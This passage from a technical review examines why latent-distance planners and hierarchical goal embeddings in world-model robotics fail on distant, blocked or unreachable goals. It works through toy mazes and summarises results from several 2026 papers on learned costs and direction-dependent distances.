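Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term measures how much the best action varies among goals of equal value, and the second measures how much of that variation the embedding captures. On the number line, with goals 4 and 6 equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. Δ_A is therefore 1 bit if the embedding is the distance, which captures none of the variation, and 0 if it is the signed difference, which captures all of it.

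The experiment used a small grid world with two movable cubes, where these quantities could be calculated exactly for many embeddings. Success depended much more on Δ_A than on how well the embedding preserved values. An embedding that stored only directions, not distances, still worked well.

In simulated robot-arm tasks from OGBench, the lower policy received perfect subgoals, so the upper policy could not have caused any failures. The learned values mostly rose along the best route, as they should, but a policy with the value-trained embedding still did much worse than one with an embedding trained together with the choice of actions. In complete agents, switching to the action-trained embedding raised success from 16% to 41% with three cubes, from 1% to 28% with four, and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images.

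Using the raw subgoal instead of an embedding keeps all the information about the goal, but it doesn't solve the problem either. The three-cube agent scored 23% this way. The upper policy has to predict every detail of the subgoal, including those that don't affect the action.

The problem is less severe for planners than for the policies tested in these experiments. A policy has to infer the action from the embedding, whereas a planner simulates actions in its model and compares the results. If the planner can recalculate the distance to the goal from each predicted position, it needs only that distance to choose an action. For example, if it is at position 5 and the goal is at position 6, a step right reduces the distance to 0 and a step left increases it to 2.

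A planner can't tell two goals apart if its encoder gives them the same vector, as in the tie between cells 3 and 8 in the corridor. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM encode the goal image without reference to the current state. Hyeon and colleagues prove that such an encoder can't give two goals the same vector if its vectors give exact values from every starting state. For example, if goals 4 and 6 shared a vector, they would have the same value from position 4, but an agent there has already reached one goal and is two steps from the other.

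The proof doesn't rule out merged goals when the values are only approximate, or accurate only from some starting states. An encoder trained only on values from position 5 could merge goals 4 and 6 without penalty, and the planner would then be equally likely to go to either. None of the three planners trains its encoder to predict values, so this cause of merging doesn't apply to them. PLDM's training also discourages merging by having a network predict the agent's action from the embeddings immediately before and after it.

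## What happens when the goal is encoded correctly but is far away or unreachable?

A planner that minimizes latent distance to the goal can fail even with a perfect encoder, because two states can have similar embeddings without a short route between them. Unlike a value function, the planner doesn't estimate whether the agent can reach the goal, so it returns a plan even when the goal is unreachable.

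### A maze with two corridors

Suppose two corridors run side by side, with cells L1 to L5 in the lower one and U1 to U5 in the upper one. A thin wall separates them, except for an opening between L5 and U5. The agent is in L3 and its goal is U1. The encoder turns each cell into its exact coordinates, the world model is perfect, and the planner checks every plan of up to five moves.

| Cell | Squared distance to U1 | Steps to U1 | Value (γ = 0.9) | Value with the opening closed |
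|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 9 | 0.39 | 0 |
| L3 (start) | 5 | 7 | 0.48 | 0 |
| L5 | 17 | 5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| U5 | 16 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| U3 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The correct route goes right, through the opening and back along the upper corridor. After five moves the agent would be in U3, where the cost is 4. But L1, directly across the wall from the goal, has a cost of only 1, so the planner sends the agent left. From L1, no five-move plan ends at a lower cost, so the agent stays there.

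Closing the opening makes the goal unreachable, but the agent still walks to L1 and stays there at a cost of 1. Exact values would distinguish the two mazes, because they rise along the correct route when the opening is there and are zero throughout the lower corridor when it is closed.

A planner that looked seven moves ahead would solve the open maze, because it would find a plan with a cost of 0. In the closed maze, the lowest cost stays at 1 however far ahead the planner looks. So a lowest cost above zero suggests that the goal is unreachable only if the plans are long enough to get to every reachable goal.

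A planner can also get stuck without walls. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that a planner can stand still forever even when its predictions are exact and its search finds the best short plan. In their example, the agent moves along the valley-shaped curve (s, s²) toward a goal at (2, 4) on the far slope. Each action increases s by at most 1/8, and the planner considers plans of five actions. At s = −1, the squared distance to the goal is 18. Five full-sized actions would bring the agent to s = −0.375 and raise the squared distance to about 20.5, so the best plan is to stand still. By the same formula, a plan that moves the agent would beat standing still only if it were at least eleven actions long.

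Liu and colleagues also tested LeWM on Push-T, a block-pushing task. When their planner aimed at the final goal, it failed in 125 of 128 runs and stalled in 100 of those failures. When it aimed at nearby frames from recorded trajectories instead, it succeeded in 89 runs. In all 89, the agent or the block moved further from its target at some point before reaching it.

### How far from the goal is the distance useful?

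Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured how quickly embedding distance stops showing which states are closer to the goal as the goal gets farther away. They took two neighbours of a recorded state, one truly closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether the closer one also had the smaller embedding distance to the goal. In the simulated maze PointMaze-Medium, LeWM's distance identified the closer neighbour 99% of the time at one hop from the goal, 59% at six hops and 51% at ten, compared with 50% for guessing. A hop is roughly one recorded move of five steps.

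Neither an unfamiliar goal nor a poorly trained encoder can explain this decline. Four widely used pretrained image and video encoders showed much the same pattern, as did comparing pixels directly. Training LeWM for ten epochs instead of one hardly extended the useful range.

Goals 200 steps away in this maze are typically 34 hops from the start, far outside that range. Only 48% of LeWM's decisions brought the agent closer to such goals. If each decision moves the agent about five hops and brings it closer with probability p, its average progress is 5 × (2p − 1) hops per decision. At p = 0.48 this is about −0.2 hops, so the agent wanders without approaching the goal.

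Sakib and colleagues' method, Graph Anchors, gives the planner a nearer target. It links recorded frames into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal, and aims at a frame six hops along that path. With the same encoder, world model and search, changing only the target raised success from 12% to 85% on goals 200 steps away. In the full method, 72% of decisions brought the agent closer. At that rate, the same formula gives 2.2 hops of progress per decision, enough to cover 34 hops in the 16 decisions the agent is allowed.

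Even with plans twice as long and more than three times as many candidates, a planner aiming at the final goal reached only 28% success, compared with 89% for Graph Anchors in the same runs. The target also has to be close, as success fell to 35% when it was twelve hops ahead.

The distance to the goal can also give too much weight to the wrong part of the image. In nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, moving the hand by 5 cm changed the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object just outside its target. A planner may therefore put the arm in the right place and ignore the object. Even with a perfect simulator, the planner solved none of 72 episodes in which it had to move an object. When it aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode, it solved 65. A planner in practical use wouldn't have that demonstration, but the result suggests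 that the distance can guide a planner if the goal is near and on a feasible route.

### Would better predictions help?

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the world model with the real simulator, so every prediction was exact. The planner looked five control steps ahead on 16 Meta-World tasks. Its success rate still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away.

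This planner scored each plan by the true distance of the hand, the gripper and the objects from their target positions, without using embeddings. A perfect encoder wouldn't have helped, because the same problem arises with any score that measures closeness to the goal and ignores the route.

On eight of the tasks, with goals twenty steps ahead, extending the plans to cover all twenty steps without increasing total computation raised success from 3.8% to 46.3% for the simulator-based planner and from 16.9% to 29.4% for the learned world model. On a drawer-closing task, the expert's next actions ranked below about three quarters of random ones when the plan covered five steps, but above all of them when it covered twenty.

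*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* compared embedding distance with actual distance in TwoRoom, where a point moves between two rooms through a door. The average embedding distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart. Beyond 150 units it fell to 19.9, so moving away from a distant goal can lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures on goals 100 steps away, the point ended further from the goal than it began.

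The paper also compared four versions of LeWM. The third column below is the rank correlation between embedding distance and true distance, where 1 means both distances rank all pairs of positions in the same order.

| Version | Prediction error | Rank correlation | Success on goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Run 0 | – | 0.85 | 66% |
| Phase 2 | 0.116 | 0.45 | 26% |
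| Original authors' weights | 0.410 | 0.42 | 14% |

Success follows the rank correlation exactly. The paper describes success as inversely related to prediction accuracy, but its figures don't quite support this, since the most accurate version came third, not last. They do show that choosing the version with the lowest prediction error would have been a mistake. The cause is unclear because there were only four versions, with one training run each, and several settings changed together.

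How much a wall matters also seems to vary between versions. An earlier study by the same researcher, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), tested this with pairs of goals at equal straight-line distances. The planner reached goals in its own room 39.1 percentage points more often than goals across the wall. The gap shrank to 12.7 points after a change in how the actions were scaled, and with another version the planner reached goals across the wall 6.4 points more often.

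### Steps that make a goal unreachable

A planner's own actions can make a reachable goal unreachable. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, built four small environments where this can happen. A cup can tip over, an agent can walk off a cliff, a Sokoban box can get stuck against a wall, and a pendulum can fall.

With goals forty steps away, three planners that used ordinary Euclidean distance failed in 38% to 52% of cup trials and 41% to 76% of cliff trials, mostly because of irreversible events. Giving the planners exact predictions hardly helped the two with better-spread embeddings. One of these, LeWM, still failed in 54% of cup trials and 42% of cliff trials. The predictions correctly showed the cup tipping, but the embedding of a tipped cup was often close to that of an upright one.

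Sense, the method Hu proposes, uses a distance that depends on direction:

d(x→y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ).

Only the coordinates that increase from x to y add to the distance. Suppose an upright cup has the embedding (2, 5) and a tipped one (2, 0). The distance from upright to tipped is 0, and the distance back is 5. Training pulls each state towards the states that follow it in the recordings and pushes it away from others. No tipped cup stands up again in the recordings, so the distance back grows without anyone labelling tipping as irreversible.

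The planner adds the distances in both directions. On the farthest goals, it failed in 0% of cup trials, 1% of cliff trials, 4% of Sokoban trials and 33% of pendulum trials. Distances that depend on direction generally helped, but not with the pendulum, which fell in 22% of trials with Sense and 20% with a version whose distance was the same both ways.

These results show that a planner can make a reachable goal unreachable by treating an irreversible step as progress. They provide little evidence about how a planner pursues a goal that is already unreachable, because in three of the four environments the agent can do nothing after such a step.

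### Has anyone tested unreachable goal images?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether latent-distance planners detect unreachable goal images. Sakib and colleagues took their goals from recordings held out of the graph, and Alrasheed and colleagues took theirs from expert demonstrations. Singh checked that every goal in the wall test was reachable. The low success rates above are therefore evidence about distant goals, not unreachable ones. It is still unknown where a planner typically ends up when its goal is unreachable.

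Hu's measure of danger is the closest thing to a direct test. After an irreversible step from s to s′, the agent can't get back to s, so a good learned distance from s′ to s should be large. Hu checked how often a randomly chosen irreversible step scored higher than a randomly chosen reversible one. With Sense, this happened 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the environment. With LeWM, whose distance is the same in both directions, it happened 39% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance. A learned distance can therefore distinguish some unreachable states from reachable ones. But the unreachable states in this test were only one step back and came from familiar environments, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar goals or impossible images.

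*PILOT* (2026) uses a video model to generate intermediate goal images for a robot, and notes that some of these are unreachable or badly timed. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) takes generated videos that break physical constraints and uses a world model to find the closest trajectory the robot could follow. This method can repair an infeasible step on the way to a goal, but it doesn't show when the goal itself is infeasible.

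A suitable test already exists for language models that control robots. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) includes scenes with unreachable targets and lets the model answer "unreachable". It measures how often the model detects these scenes and how often it gives a false alarm in a reachable one. Designers might give a latent-distance planner the same option by having it reject goals whose lowest cost is above a threshold. No threshold would work with five-move plans in the two-corridor maze, because the agent ends at a cost of 1 in both versions.

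### Do learned costs supply the missing signal?

Several methods keep the planner's search but replace or reshape the distance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* trains a small network to predict how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. Mylonas and Spyropoulos start the agent near the goal, then gradually further away. They train a small network on the successful runs to give later observations a lower cost than earlier ones, and also use partial progress in failed runs. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes RC-aux, which trains LeWM together with a network that estimates whether the agent can get from one state to another within a given number of steps.

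| Method | Task | Success with embedding distance | Success with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps (*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*) | TwoRoom, goals 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |
| Ordered observations (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | DotWall | 54% | 98% |
| RC-aux (Li and colleagues) | Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |

All three tasks involve a wall with a way through. In DotWall, when the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, using a learned cost raised success from 4 of 23 runs to 22 of 23. In TwoRoom, the network predicted 24% more steps between positions on opposite sides of the wall than between equally distant positions in the same room, whereas embedding distance was 4% lower across the wall. A learned cost can therefore restore much of the information that embedding distance leaves out for distant reachable goals.

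Whether it would also recognise an unreachable goal depends on the training examples. The TwoRoom network trains only on pairs from the same recording and averages its predictions over both directions. In the earlier corridor with a one-way door, it would learn that cell 4 is three steps from cell 1 and predict the same distance for the impossible trip back. Hindsight relabelling produces the same error in value functions. DotWall training needs successful runs for each goal, so an unreachable goal would contribute no training examples.

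RC-aux does have examples of failure, because it labels a target as unreachable if it comes from another recording or if the agent took too many steps to get there. This should limit overestimation, but it also produces false negatives. In the example maze with the west and east rooms, RC-aux would label the east room as unreachable from the west room, because no single recording contains both.

The RC-aux planner also uses the estimate only to lower the cost of promising plans. It multiplies the usual cost by 1 − λR, where R is the estimated chance of reaching the goal within the plan's remaining steps and λ sets how much R counts. With λ = 1, a plan with a cost of 4 and R = 0.9 drops to 0.4, while a plan with a cost of 3 and R = 0.1 drops only to 2.7, so the planner chooses the first. If the goal is unreachable and R is 0 for both, the costs stay at 4 and 3, and the planner carries out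 the second plan, as it would have without RC-aux.

An exact R would also be 0 for any goal too far away to reach within the plan. From L3 in the two-corridor maze, the goal is seven moves away, so every five-move plan would have R = 0 whether or not the opening was closed.

Graph Anchors discards a similar signal. If the graph contains no path to the goal, the planner aims straight at the goal image anyway. Designers could make it stop instead, but a missing path may only mean that nobody recorded one. The graph could also include an impossible path, such as one that goes backwards through a one-way door, because it links similar frames from different recordings in both directions.

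### Does overestimation come back?

A learned cost could bring back part of the overestimation problem. LeWM's standard search compares 9,000 plans for each decision, and it will tend to select plans whose learned cost is too low, much as taking the highest action value tends to select overestimates. However, a network trained on recorded step counts avoids the errors that temporal-difference learning passes on from round to round.

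Learned costs become less reliable on the states a planner imagines. With the original LeWM weights, the step-predicting network in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* had an average error of 10.4 steps on real frames and 18.0 on imagined ones. Training on both kinds cut these errors to 7.4 and 8.2, but the planner still reached only 34% of distant goals. A simpler cost, which decoded the agent's position with a linear formula and measured its distance to the goal, reached 70%. Sakib and colleagues saw a larger drop on six Meta-World tasks. A learned cost succeeded in 68% of runs when the simulator supplied the outcomes of each plan, and in almost none when the world model predicted them. Neither paper reports whether the costs were too low or too high, so overestimation is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

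Sakib and colleagues also found that a learned value function can be too uniform to check whether one state can be reached from another. In PointMaze-Medium, a method called GCIVL estimated that nearly every pair of states was about 24 or 25 steps apart. An existing planner that links states below a distance threshold accepted none of the candidate links at a threshold of 16 and all of them at 32. It reached none of the goals 200 steps away. GCIVL was trained only briefly in this test, and the researchers expect that longer training would lessen the problem.

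A more promising check would be trained on several kinds of failure, like the evaluator Zhao and colleagues tested in grid worlds, and would let the planner reject a goal. It would also have to estimate only the outward trip. Hu's planner adds the return trip, which helps it avoid accidents, but a threshold on the total could reject a goal that the agent could reach in one step through a one-way door.
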